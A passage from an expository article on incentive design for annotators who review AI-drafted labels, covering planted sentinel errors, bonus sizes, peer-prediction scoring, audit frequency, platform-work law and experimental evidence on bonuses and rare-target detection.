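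When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no AI use. The drop from four people to none is encouraging but could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk did not make people do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants there may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless or off-topic answers.

Researchers who collect written answers online report the problem too. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 said they had seen some written by AI, though this doesn't show how many workers used it. Of those 44, 63.6% mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected AI users took longer (a median of about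 ten minutes, compared with six), but the difference was not statistically significant. A principal who looks only for fast workers may therefore miss many who use AI.

People who train AI models do work that is closer to annotation. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on projects where people rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. One said that using AI was the quickest way to be dismissed and that many people had been caught. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, said it prohibits AI use and removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. According to an internal document, reviewers should not rely on AI detectors and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for signs such as repetitive wording and AI-style punctuation, but an annotator who only clicks "correct" or "incorrect" produces no text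 to check for these signs.

Some employers monitor annotators' screens instead. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes a tool that took screenshots at random times, some of which showed ChatGPT open in another tab. An annotator could presumably avoid detection by using ChatGPT on a second device.

### What a second model does to the incentive

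A second AI model is likely to be better at finding planted errors than natural ones. The principal plants an error by altering a label that the AI got right, so the item may well be easy for other models too. But a model trained on similar data may make the same natural mistakes as the AI.

Suppose a second model catches 90% of planted errors and 30% of natural ones, supplies the right answer when it does, and never raises a false alarm. Annotators correct whatever it flags. They then have to decide how carefully to check the remaining tasks, only a few of which are sentinels. If the AI is wrong on 1% of ordinary tasks, the annotator's belief that an unflagged task is a sentinel is

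r = (0.1 × 0.1) / [(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.997)] = 0.011.

With a $5 bonus, effort on those tasks falls to about 0.055. Annotators correct 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.055, or 91%, of sentinels, but only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.055, or 34%, of natural errors. After the cost of effort, they earn about 45 cents per task, more than three times what they would earn by checking without the second model. The principal pays this mostly for the second model's work, and could have run that model directly.

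This harm arises because the second model catches 90% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones. If it caught 30% of both, the belief on unflagged tasks would be about 0.072 and effort on them would be 0.36. Annotators would then catch 55% of natural errors, slightly more than the 50% they catch without outside help. An outside AI can therefore be useful in a sentinel scheme, provided planted errors are as hard for it to catch as natural ones.

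A principal could test planted errors on popular models and discard those that the models find easily. If the sentinels were only errors that the annotators' model missed, annotators would again put effort of about 0.5 into unflagged tasks, and would catch 65% of natural errors. But the principal may not know which models annotators use, and would have to repeat the test whenever a better one appeared. Past AI mistakes need the same testing, because a newer model may find errors that an older one made.

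### Paying for what the AI does not know

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule for detecting annotators who copy labels from an AI. The rule is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with each other when nobody knows the true ones. Paying annotators simply for agreeing would reward two people who copied the same AI. To avoid this, whoever is collecting the labels also generates AI labels, and the rule measures agreement between annotators that those labels do not explain.

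Suppose annotators label online comments as toxic or harmless, and the principal groups together all the comments that an AI calls harmless. An annotator gains a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same comment, and loses a point if their label for that comment matches the colleague's label for a different comment in the group. If both copied the AI, they would label every comment harmless, so they would agree equally often in both comparisons and score zero. Annotators who read the comments would tend to mark the same few as toxic, so they would agree more often about the same comment than about different ones.

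Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on two existing sets of human labels, one covering 3,459 social media comments and the other 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random, or usually gave the most common label. On the comparisons, a real worker scored higher than a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the four other methods. On the comments, the advantage was only one or two percentage points.

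The principal's AI labels in this test also came from GPT-4. The rule's main condition is that two careful people share more information with each other than a copied label shares with either of them or with another copied label. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held when the principal and the cheaters used the same model. When the models differed, copied labels were often still clearly related to the human ones, even after accounting for the principal's labels. The five models they tried are far weaker than current ones, and a stronger model might reproduce more of what people agree on.

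The rule also works best against people who copy the AI on some tasks and read the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that annotators who read every item and then combine their own answer with the AI's can sometimes outscore honest ones. They consider this unrealistic as a form of low-effort cheating, but reviewing an AI draft requires annotators to combine the two answers.

Applied to pre-annotation, the rule would stop rewarding people for copying, but it would not restore the incentive to check. Suppose two annotators see the same draft with two possible labels and work at efforts e and f. If the principal uses the draft as the AI label, the first annotator's expected score is

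2 × p × (1 − p) × e × f.

Two annotators who accept everything now score zero, and checking never lowers anyone's expected score, as it could under ordinary agreement pay. But the gain from effort is still roughly proportional to p. If the AI errs on 1% of tasks and a colleague's effort is 0.5, the principal would have to pay about $50 per point to keep an annotator's effort at 0.5. An annotator whose colleague checks nothing gains nothing by checking, so both checking nothing remains an equilibrium at any reward.

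## How often should one audit, and how much should one pay?

For a risk-neutral annotator, the effort condition constrains only the product of the sentinel rate and the bonus, so a $5 bonus on one task in ten works as well as a $50 bonus on one in a hundred. The principal must choose between them on other grounds.

Yin and colleagues look for that reason in the principal's budget. Their principal has AI predictions for a large set of items and wants to estimate an average, such as the share of people who approve of a political message. There is only enough money for annotators to review some of the items. The principal chooses which items to send for review, how many of those to turn into sentinels, and how large a bonus to pay, and wants the most precise estimate the budget can buy. (Figures below without a named source come from the running example.)

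The expected cost of one reviewed task is

w0 + ρ × b × q(e) + ρ × k.

The first two terms are the base pay and the expected bonus. The third covers k, the cost of making one sentinel, which might include an expert's fee for establishing the true label. With a sentinel rate of 10%, a $5 bonus and free sentinels, each reviewed task costs $0.50, so $1,000 pays for 2,000 reviewed tasks. If each sentinel costs $1 to make, the cost per reviewed task rises to $0.60.

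Yin and colleagues define k as the cost per sentinel, but their budget constraint adds ρk only once for the whole project. With 2,000 reviewed tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and a k of $1, the constraint would budget 10 cents in total for about 200 sentinels. The formula above includes the cost of every sentinel.

### From corrections to an estimate

The estimate starts with the AI's prediction for every item, f(X), where X stands for what the principal knows about the item. Wherever an annotator reviewed an ordinary item and submitted a label Y, the estimate adds the correction Y − f(X), multiplied by

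1 / [π(X) × (1 − ρ) × q(e)].

The factors 1 − ρ and q(e) again adjust for tasks lost to sentinels and errors that annotators missed. The new factor, π(X), is the probability that the principal sends an item like this one for review. The product in the brackets is the probability that an AI error becomes a correction, and dividing by it weights each correction to account for the errors that nobody found.

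Suppose 54% of 10,000 people approve, but the AI's predictions put approval at 50% because it marked 400 supporters as opponents. The principal sends a random 20% of the items for review, with a sentinel rate of 10% and annotator effort of 0.5. Each error then has a 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%, chance of being corrected, so annotators correct about 36 of the 400. Weighting each correction by 1/0.09, or about 11, restores the 400 missing supporters. The number of corrections varies by chance with a standard deviation of about six, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.64 percentage points.

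Yin and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, assuming that, among similar items, annotators are as likely to catch a small error as a large one. This assumption matters little when there are only two labels, but it is doubtful when the labels are numbers. Suppose half of the AI's errors overstate someone's income by $10,000, and annotators catch 80% of these. The other half understate it by $5,000, and annotators catch 20%. The correction should subtract an average of $2,500 per error, but an estimate that uses the average detection probability of 50% would subtract $7,000.

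The next step is to find the design that makes the estimate most precise. Lemma 5.2 of Yin and colleagues shows that the only part of the variance the principal can influence is the average of

(Y_true − f(X))² / [π(X) × (1 − ρ) × q(e)],

where Y_true is the correct label. The square of a correction carries the square of its weight, but the correction appears only with a probability of one over the weight, so one factor of the weight cancels. The rest of the variance is the same for every design.

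Doubling the chance that annotators catch an error therefore improves precision as much as doubling the number of items they review. A principal who wants a precise estimate should minimise the expected cost of a reviewed task divided by (1 − ρ) × q(e), which might be called the cost per full check. In the running example with free sentinels, this cost is $0.50/(0.9 × 0.5), or $1.11.

By the same lemma, the best review probability π(X) is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on items of that kind. With labels of 0 and 1, the expected squared error is the error rate, so an item that the AI has a 4% chance of getting wrong should go to an annotator twice as often as one with a 1% chance. The rule uses a square root because each extra review of the same kind of item reduces the variance by less than the one before.

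### The best rate and the best bonus

Yin and colleagues solve the problem first for a fixed bonus. A higher sentinel rate then makes annotators more careful, but the principal pays more bonuses and gets fewer usable labels. If sentinels cost nothing to make, the rate that balances these effects in the running example is

ρ = [√(w0 × (w0 + b²)) − w0] / b².

With base pay of $0.25, a $2 bonus and free sentinels, this gives a best sentinel rate of about 19.5% and effort of about 0.39. If each sentinel costs $1 to make, the best rate falls to 17.9%. The table shows the results for larger bonuses, also with free sentinels.

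| Bonus | Best sentinel rate | Effort | Expected pay per task | Cost per full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 19.5% | 0.39 | $0.40 | $1.28 |
| $5 | 9.0% | 0.45 | $0.45 | $1.10 |
| $50 | 0.99% | 0.495 | $0.50 | $1.01 |
| $500 | 0.10% | 0.4995 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

They then fix the sentinel rate and choose the bonus. The expected bonus is e² per task, so the cost per full check is (w0 + e²)/[(1 − ρ) × e]. This cost is lowest when e = √w0, which requires a bonus of √w0/ρ. The running example, with base pay of $0.25 and a sentinel rate of 10%, already uses the best bonus for that rate, $5, which gives an effort of 0.5.

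At this optimum, the principal spends as much on bonuses as on base pay. If annotators put in less effort, the principal would be paying the base for too little checking. If they put in more, the last bit of effort would cost more than reviewing extra items. The optimal effort per task therefore rises with base pay, reaching full effort at a base of $1.

The best bonus is also the same for every item, even when the AI is much more likely to be wrong on some than on others. The principal deals with those differences by sending risky items for review more often. Once every risky item goes to an annotator, the principal can't raise the review rate any further, and a larger bonus on those items may be worthwhile.

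Neither formula includes the AI's error rate or the cost of a mistake, because both are for deciding how to spend a given budget, not whether the budget is worth spending.

### Why not audit almost never?

The last column of the table keeps falling as the bonus grows. If the principal can choose both the sentinel rate ρ and the bonus, effort stays at √w0 and the cost per full check is 2√w0/(1 − ρ), or $1/(1 − ρ) in the running example. This cost falls toward $1 as ρ approaches zero, but there is no best rate because a rate of exactly zero gives no incentive.

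Yin and colleagues avoid this result by fixing either the sentinel rate or the bonus in each example, and they note that market or institutional factors often constrain one of them. Their published algorithm also takes the sentinel rate as an input.

Rare audits save only a modest amount when sentinels are free. Auditing one task in a hundred instead of one in ten cuts the cost per full check by 9%, from $1.11 to $1.01, and even rarer audits can save only another 1%. If each sentinel costs $1 to make, the same change from one in ten to one in a hundred cuts the cost by 22%.

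Economists have known this kind of result since Becker asked in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) how a society could deter crime at the lowest cost. If offenders are risk-neutral, they respond only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Society can then spend less on police and courts by convicting fewer people and punishing each more severely, and the best probability of conviction is "arbitrarily close to zero".

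Becker found that risk aversion strengthens the case for rare, harsh punishment, because people who dislike risk especially fear a large loss. But sentinel bonuses are gains, so risk aversion makes rare audits more expensive.

*Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) reaches a similar result for online workers who classify images without an AI draft. The firm monitors them by sometimes giving the same image to a second worker and comparing the answers. If the firm can commit to reporting truthfully when it has monitored, it should do so with a probability as close to zero as possible and pay a very large wage when the answers match. The expected wage is the same at any monitoring rate, so monitoring less often saves the cost of duplicate work.

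An earlier version of the paper, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (2013), gives an example in which looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents, 5% of images are obscene, and each job contains ten images. A firm that pays only when it has checked all ten answers spends about 5 cents per image. Workers have to trust the firm under this arrangement, which Bohren and Kravitz call "implausible" because the firm can avoid paying by not checking.

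If workers instead receive their wage unless the firm can show a mismatch, the cost is just under 10 cents per image. Rare checks are then a bad idea, since workers who guess get paid whenever nobody checks. By the formula in the 2016 version, the firm in this example does best by sending about 80% of images to two workers.

A sentinel scheme is of the first kind, because the principal pays the bonus only on audited tasks. A principal who announces a 10% audit rate but secretly plants no sentinels saves 25 cents per task in bonuses and gets more usable labels. Annotators cannot see which tasks are sentinels, so they can judge the principal's honesty only by how often they receive bonuses. With the $5 bonus, an annotator working at effort 0.5 has only a 0.6% chance of earning no bonus in 100 tasks, so receiving none is good evidence that the principal is cheating. With the $50 bonus, the chance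 is 61%, so receiving none is very weak evidence.

The principal could make the promise more credible by revealing the sentinels and their correct answers after each batch, but those items would be hard to reuse, and annotators could study them for cues that identify sentinels. Alternatively, the principal could put 25 cents per task into a fund and divide it among annotators in proportion to the sentinels they correct. Planting fewer sentinels would then save no bonus money, and with many similar annotators, effort would still settle at 0.5.

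### Equal care, unequal pay

Rare audits also make pay depend more on luck. In the table, every annotator does 100 tasks at effort 0.5 and has an expected bonus income of $25, plus $25 in base pay.

| Sentinel rate | Bonus | Standard deviation of bonus income | Annotators who earn no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $11 | 0.6% |
| 5% | $10 | $16 | 8% |
| 1% | $50 | $35 | 61% |
| 0.1% | $500 | $112 | 95% |

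These annotators all work equally hard, but at a sentinel rate of 1%, 61% of them earn exactly what they would have earned by accepting every label unread. Another 30% receive one bonus and earn $75, and the remaining 9% earn at least $125. Much of this luck would even out over thousands of tasks, but many online jobs are short.

The principal can reduce the role of luck in bonus pay by planting a fixed number of sentinels in each batch instead of drawing each task at random. With exactly ten sentinels in 100 tasks and a $5 bonus, the standard deviation of total bonus pay falls from $11 to $8. But a very small fixed number is risky, because an annotator who knows that a batch contains one sentinel, and who has just corrected an obvious error, has less reason to check the rest.

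Annotators can count only on their base pay, which matters if they are entitled to a minimum wage. Suppose the 100 tasks take four hours and the minimum wage is $10 an hour, or $40 in total. With the $5 bonus, 12% of careful annotators would earn less than that.

Topping up the pay of anyone who earns less than $40 removes the incentive to check when the bonus is $5. An annotator who reads nothing receives $40, while one who works at effort 0.5 receives $50.81 on average, or $38.31 after subtracting the cost of effort. The first three bonuses only replace the top-up, so annotators do best by not checking at all. With the $50 bonus, a top-up would reduce effort only to about 0.40, because one bonus is far larger than the shortfall, but about two-thirds of annotators would need the top-up.

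Raising base pay to 40 cents per task protects everyone and leaves a risk-neutral annotator's incentive unchanged, but it increases the cost per 100 tasks from $50 to $65. A principal limited to $50 would have to cut the bonus to about $3.16, and effort would drop to 0.32.

Yin and colleagues say in their impact statement that anyone using such a scheme should ensure fair wages and transparent policies. New labour rules may require some of this. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work. It covers online data labelling and requires clear information about pay, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Platform workers in an employment relationship must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, but for others governments need only consider whether one should apply. Countries must still decide whether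 to ratify the convention (National Law Review, *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work*, 2026).

The European Union's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with monitoring. It requires platforms to tell workers about automated performance evaluation by their first working day, according to Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The EU Platform Work Directive*. It also covers work done entirely online (Mondaq, *EU Platform Work Directive*), so a labelling platform that scores sentinels automatically could well fall under it. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, but *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November.

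The principal can tell annotators about the audits without undermining the audits, because it needs to hide only which tasks are sentinels. Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the directive gives workers the right to human review of significant decisions. An annotator who disputes a missed bonus would presumably need to see the sentinel and its supposed correct answer, and the principal would then have to retire that item.

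### What if the principal is wrong about detection?

The estimate divides every correction by q(e), which depends on effort the principal cannot see. Yin and colleagues therefore derive q(e) from the model of how annotators respond to the bonus. If annotators respond less than the model predicts, the estimate will be biased.

In the approval example, suppose the principal assumes that annotators catch 80% of errors when they really catch 40%. The corrections then make up for only half of the AI's 4-point error:

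0.50 + 0.04 × (0.4/0.8) = 0.52.

The principal reports 52% approval when the true figure is 54%. Reviewing more items does not correct this error, because it only brings the estimate closer to 52%.

This error is not visible in the confidence interval. If the 10,000 people are the whole population of interest and the principal reviews 20% of them at a sentinel rate of 10%, the 95% interval runs from about 51.3% to 52.7% with the wrong detection probability and from about 52.6% to 55.4% with the correct one. The wrong assumption halves the width of the interval because it gives each correction half the weight it should have.

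The principal can estimate q(e) from the share of sentinels that annotators correct, instead of relying on the model. This works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. If detection varies by type of task, the principal needs a separate estimate for each type. Estimating q(e) this way is also a reason to audit more often, since rare audits provide few sentinels to estimate from.

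The approval example shows how large this effect is. The principal reviews 2,000 items and keeps effort at 0.5 by adjusting the bonus. If the principal knew q(e), cutting the sentinel rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.64 to 0.60 percentage points. If the principal has to estimate q(e) from this batch, the same cut raises the standard deviation from 0.70 to 1.08 points, because the number of sentinels falls from about 200 to about 20, and at a rate of 0.1% it would fall to about two.

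There is now a best sentinel rate even if annotators are risk-neutral. When sentinels are free, effort is fixed, and all the AI's errors push the average in the same direction, it satisfies approximately

ρ / (1 − ρ) = √(p × (1 − q(e))).

The left side is the ratio of sentinels to ordinary tasks. If the AI is wrong on 4% of items and annotators catch half the errors, the best rate is about 12%. It falls to about 7% when the AI is wrong on 1% of items. The best rate does not depend on how many items annotators review. If the AI's errors partly cancel out, the total correction is smaller, so a mistake in q(e) matters less and fewer sentinels are enough. A principal could also combine results from several batches, as long as annotators' effort stays about the same.

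### The simulated savings

Yin and colleagues test their design on real survey answers, protein data and incomes, but they simulate all the annotators, who behave as in the running example.

The main test uses the Pew Research Center's post-election approval survey. A prediction model guesses each person's answer from details such as age and gender, and simulated annotators correct some of the guesses. Three other methods serve as comparisons. One uses only the annotators' labels, another adds corrections from a random sample to the AI's predictions, and a third, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, concentrates on items where the prediction is uncertain. Yin and colleagues pay the annotators in all three enough to sustain effort of 0.8, and adjust the estimates for the errors the annotators still miss.

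The sentinel design produces confidence intervals of the same width for about 80% less money. The second test measures how strongly a chemical modification of proteins is associated with regions that lack a fixed structure, and the saving there is about 70%. The third test estimates how income varies with age in California census data, and the sentinel design again gives narrower intervals than the other methods.

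These savings are hard to judge because the paper does not give the formula by which the other methods pay their annotators. If they pay a reward for each correct label and the AI is wrong on 20% of items, effort of 0.8 requires a $4 reward, and each full check costs $4.80. The running example's $1.11 is 77% less, which is close to the reported savings. But if they paid the same $0.25 base plus a bounty for each genuine error that annotators corrected, a full check would also cost $1.11, before the cost of verifying the corrections, and the sentinel design would save nothing on payments.

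The published algorithm also contains an error. It sets the cost of each sampled item at w0 + ρk, omitting the expected bonus, which the budget constraint includes. At the bonus the algorithm uses, the expected bonus equals w0, so if sentinels are cheap, the true cost is about twice that. With base pay of $0.25 and a budget of $1,000, the algorithm would sample 4,000 items, which would cost about $2,000 in total. The paper's mathematical solution does include the bonus. If the simulations follow the algorithm as printed, the savings of 80% and 70% would shrink to about 60% and 40%. Yin and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check which formula it uses.

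Yin and colleagues also got narrower intervals in their simulation of annotators who undervalue the bonus. This is weak evidence for the method because assuming too high a detection probability also narrows the intervals, as in the approval example. A better test is how often the intervals contain the true value. The result depends on whether the estimate divides by the detection probability the principal assumed or the one the simulated annotators actually had. A real principal would know only the assumed probability, unless they could learn the actual one from the sentinels.

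## Do bonuses and planted errors make people more careful?

No published experiment appears to have paid real annotators a bonus for correcting planted AI errors. Yin and colleagues simulated all of their annotators. The evidence therefore has to come from related experiments that either paid people for accurate work or planted rare targets for people to find, mostly without paying for each target.

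A direct test would need to be large. It would have to show that annotators catch more of the AI's natural errors, and a good AI makes few. To detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 50%, at the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 385 natural errors in each group. If the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks, that means 7,700 tasks per group, and if it is wrong on 1%, 38,500. (These figures, like others in this section without a named source, are calculated for illustration.)

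### A small prize for the best annotators

The emissions study by Beck and colleagues comes closest to such a test. Annotators reviewed labels they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written all the errors. They copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables: the wrong year, the wrong scope, a slip such as two confused digits, or a figure that broke the tutorial's rules.

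Beck and colleagues split annotators into eight groups by varying three things independently. The first was whether annotators had to type in the right value after rejecting a label. The second was the AI's labels on the first three tables, which were all wrong for half the annotators and all right for the other half. The third was a bonus: just before the task, half of all annotators saw a screen offering the most accurate 10% £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee. Everyone then reviewed the same seven tables in random order, four with wrong labels and three with right ones, and only these seven counted towards the results.

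The bonus had no meaningful effect. Annotators who could win it rejected slightly more labels, including correct ones, but were no more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators may already have been doing their best, the bonus may have been too small, or annotators may not have believed they could win it.

A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Annotators got about 67% of the seven labels right. Suppose an annotator has that chance of getting each label right, and the prize goes to everyone with a perfect score and enough of those with six right to make up 10% of annotators. Raising their accuracy to 77% would increase their chance of winning from 10% to about 22%, for an expected gain of 9 pence. Annotators spent about nine minutes on the ten tables, so at the flat fee's rate, 9 pence pays for less than half a minute of extra work.

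A bigger prize would not have tested the sentinel condition, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored labels (57%), and accuracy-based pay works well at that error rate. In the running example, a reward of 88 cents per correct label would keep effort at 0.5. The prize also depended on rank, so an annotator's reward for extra care varied with how well other annotators did. Beck and colleagues knew which labels were wrong and could have paid a fixed bonus for each error corrected, but their prize money would have paid only about 3 pence per corrected error.

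The first three tables had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. In the model, annotators check more carefully after seeing that the AI is often wrong, if they are paid for accuracy. But three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, and half the annotators were not paid for accuracy.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the money. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the 2,784 annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong labels and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct labels. The sceptics' advantage may not hold with a more accurate AI. In this test, rejecting every label would have scored 57%, and accepting every label only 43%. With an AI that is wrong on 1% of tasks, a readiness to reject labels could easily do more harm than good.

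Beck and colleagues estimated in two ways how the requirement to type in a correction affected accuracy. In the direct comparison, annotators who faced the requirement were right on 68% of labels and the others on 66%, a statistically significant difference. The regression showed no difference in accuracy, but it controls for the time annotators spent, which the requirement may have changed. Because the requirement was assigned at random, the direct comparison is probably the better estimate of its effect.

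The requirement led annotators to reject fewer labels and miss more errors. Both analyses show that it also led them to wrongly reject fewer correct labels. Accuracy rose by two points despite the extra missed errors, so the share of correct labels that annotators wrongly rejected must have fallen by at least 4.7 points. With an AI that is wrong on 5% of tasks, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by more, even though annotators would still miss more of the AI's errors.

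### Errors that effort does not catch

Annotators in the emissions study caught 82% of slips, about 77% of labels taken from the wrong year or scope, and 31% of accounting errors. The model assumes that full effort catches every error (q(1) = 1). If that is true, annotators must have made much less effort on the accounting errors, and a large enough bonus would get them to catch those errors too.

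One table suggests that some mistakes came from a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of effort. The AI's figure for the company BlackBerry was right, but to see this an annotator had to know that there are two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of annotators accepted the label, though an annotator making no effort would have accepted it. The other 79% were evidently working, since they rejected the label and, in half the groups, also had to type in a replacement.

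Suppose the same is true of the accounting errors, and that even full effort catches only 31% of them, so q(e) = 0.31e. With a $5 bonus and a sentinel rate of 10%, the annotator in the running example would choose effort 0.155 on these tasks and catch about 5% of the errors. A bonus of about $32 would produce full effort, at an expected cost of $1 per task, but 69% of the errors would still get through. The principal should then spend the money on training, clearer rules or people who know accounting.

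Expertise doesn't guarantee that people catch errors either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of those ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught at two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

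Experts missed nearly half of the planted four-point errors, so on matters of judgement like this one, sentinels of that size may not be too obvious to serve as a fair test. The experts also objected to some correct ratings. If the AI were wrong on 1% of ratings and the experts behaved the same way, they would object to about 22 correct ratings for every error they caught.

### Larger bonuses

The prize in the emissions study may have been too small. The experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered a much larger one. Raters recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without AI help, a second saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence, and a third also saw its reasoning and verdict. In the bonus version of each condition, raters who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right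 doubled their pay for the hour.

The researchers measured accuracy on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The bonus made no significant difference. Raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with flat pay and 68.9% with the bonus. Those who saw only search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time with flat pay and 72.4% with the bonus. Those who saw the full output also did slightly worse with the bonus.

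The bonus seemed to help with the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people. On these, raters without AI help improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons, so it could be chance. But there was no sign that the bonus helped people resist a wrong verdict. Raters who saw the full output, including the verdict, still did much worse on these sentences than raters who had the same bonus and no AI help. People who check pre-annotated labels are in the same position as the raters who saw the verdict. However, an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that higher stakes reduced over-reliance on AI.

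Raters also seemed to take longer over each sentence when they could earn the bonus, by about the same amount in every condition. If so, the bonus led to some extra effort but little gain in accuracy. This differs from the failure in the theory, where annotators stop trying because the effort isn't worth it to them. The comparison is weakened by timing, since the researchers ran the bonus versions with AI help a week after the flat-pay versions. The fact-checker was also wrong on 40% of these sentences, so the experiment is weak evidence about how bonuses would work with an AI that is seldom wrong.

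*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that clear rules and higher pay both improved performance. Participants annotated images for £4.50 an hour, and those in the incentive groups received a further £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. In a pilot without the bonus, people got 77.2% of answers right, which would be accurate enough to earn the bonus about 59% of the time. Ten more percentage points of accuracy would raise that chance to 87%, adding 84 pence to the expected bonus, compared with about 9 pence for the same improvement in the emissions study. The larger reward could explain why this bonus worked and the other didn't, but so could differences between the tasks.

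Older research on crowd workers is mixed on performance pay. Beck and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2015) for the view that it increases engagement, and Shaw and colleagues (2011) and Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) for finding no effect. (Yin, Chen and Sun are not the team that proposed sentinel tasks.) Beck and colleagues also note that higher flat fees do not consistently improve labels, which is what the theory predicts.

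*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 studies that described their pay, 47 combined base pay with a bonus and five offered only a bonus. The review reports that another 41 offered only base pay, but that would bring the total to 93 rather than 88. Its count of 83 studies with base pay implies that the correct number is 36.

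Only 52 of the 97 studies in that count reported a bonus of any kind. Much of what researchers know about over-reliance on AI therefore comes from people on flat pay. When these people accept wrong AI advice, researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause is a bias in how people think or a sensible response to being paid the same whether or not they are right.

### People miss what they rarely see

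Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An annotator who reviews the output of a very accurate AI is also looking for something rare.

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets simply because the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images of baggage for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency.

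The low-prevalence effect, as psychologists call it, has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

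The incentive model and the psychology both predict that people will miss more errors as the AI improves, but for different reasons. In the model, annotators decide that checking isn't worth the effort. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Annotators whose attention drifts haven't decided to put in less effort, and may not notice the drift. A bonus could still give them a reason to fight it. The study that recounts Wolfe's figures found that intrinsic motivation reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. But a bonus may act on attention less precisely than the first-order condition suggests.

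### Planting targets without paying for them

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted known targets among rare ones, much as a principal plants sentinels. The participants were students who received course credit but no payment for finding the targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of 250 ordinary screens contained one. In one half of the experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 screens with feedback. For some students, these screens were scattered among the ordinary ones and always contained a T, while for the rest they came in a single block in the middle and half contained a T.

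Both versions increased the share of targets that students found on the ordinary screens, with hardly any false alarms. Students also took longer to decide that a screen had no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

Yin and colleagues' model cannot explain this result. In the model, annotators make no effort without a bonus, however many errors the principal plants. The students searched better, and perhaps harder, when targets were more common, although they earned nothing for it. Sentinels may therefore improve checking somewhat even without a bonus.

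The second experiment showed that the benefit is narrow. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of 150 ordinary screens. Becker and colleagues again planted 50 targets, but varied the mix of Ts and Os. The table shows the effect on each letter according to its share of the planted targets. The middle column is calculated from the design. The last column gives the average change in the share of targets found on ordinary screens, divided by how much that change varied between students. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

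| Letter's share of the planted targets | Share of all screens with that letter | Standardised change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Without planted targets, each letter appeared on 10% of screens. Planting only Ts raised their frequency to 32.5% and slightly lowered that of Os. Students found many more Ts but no more Os.

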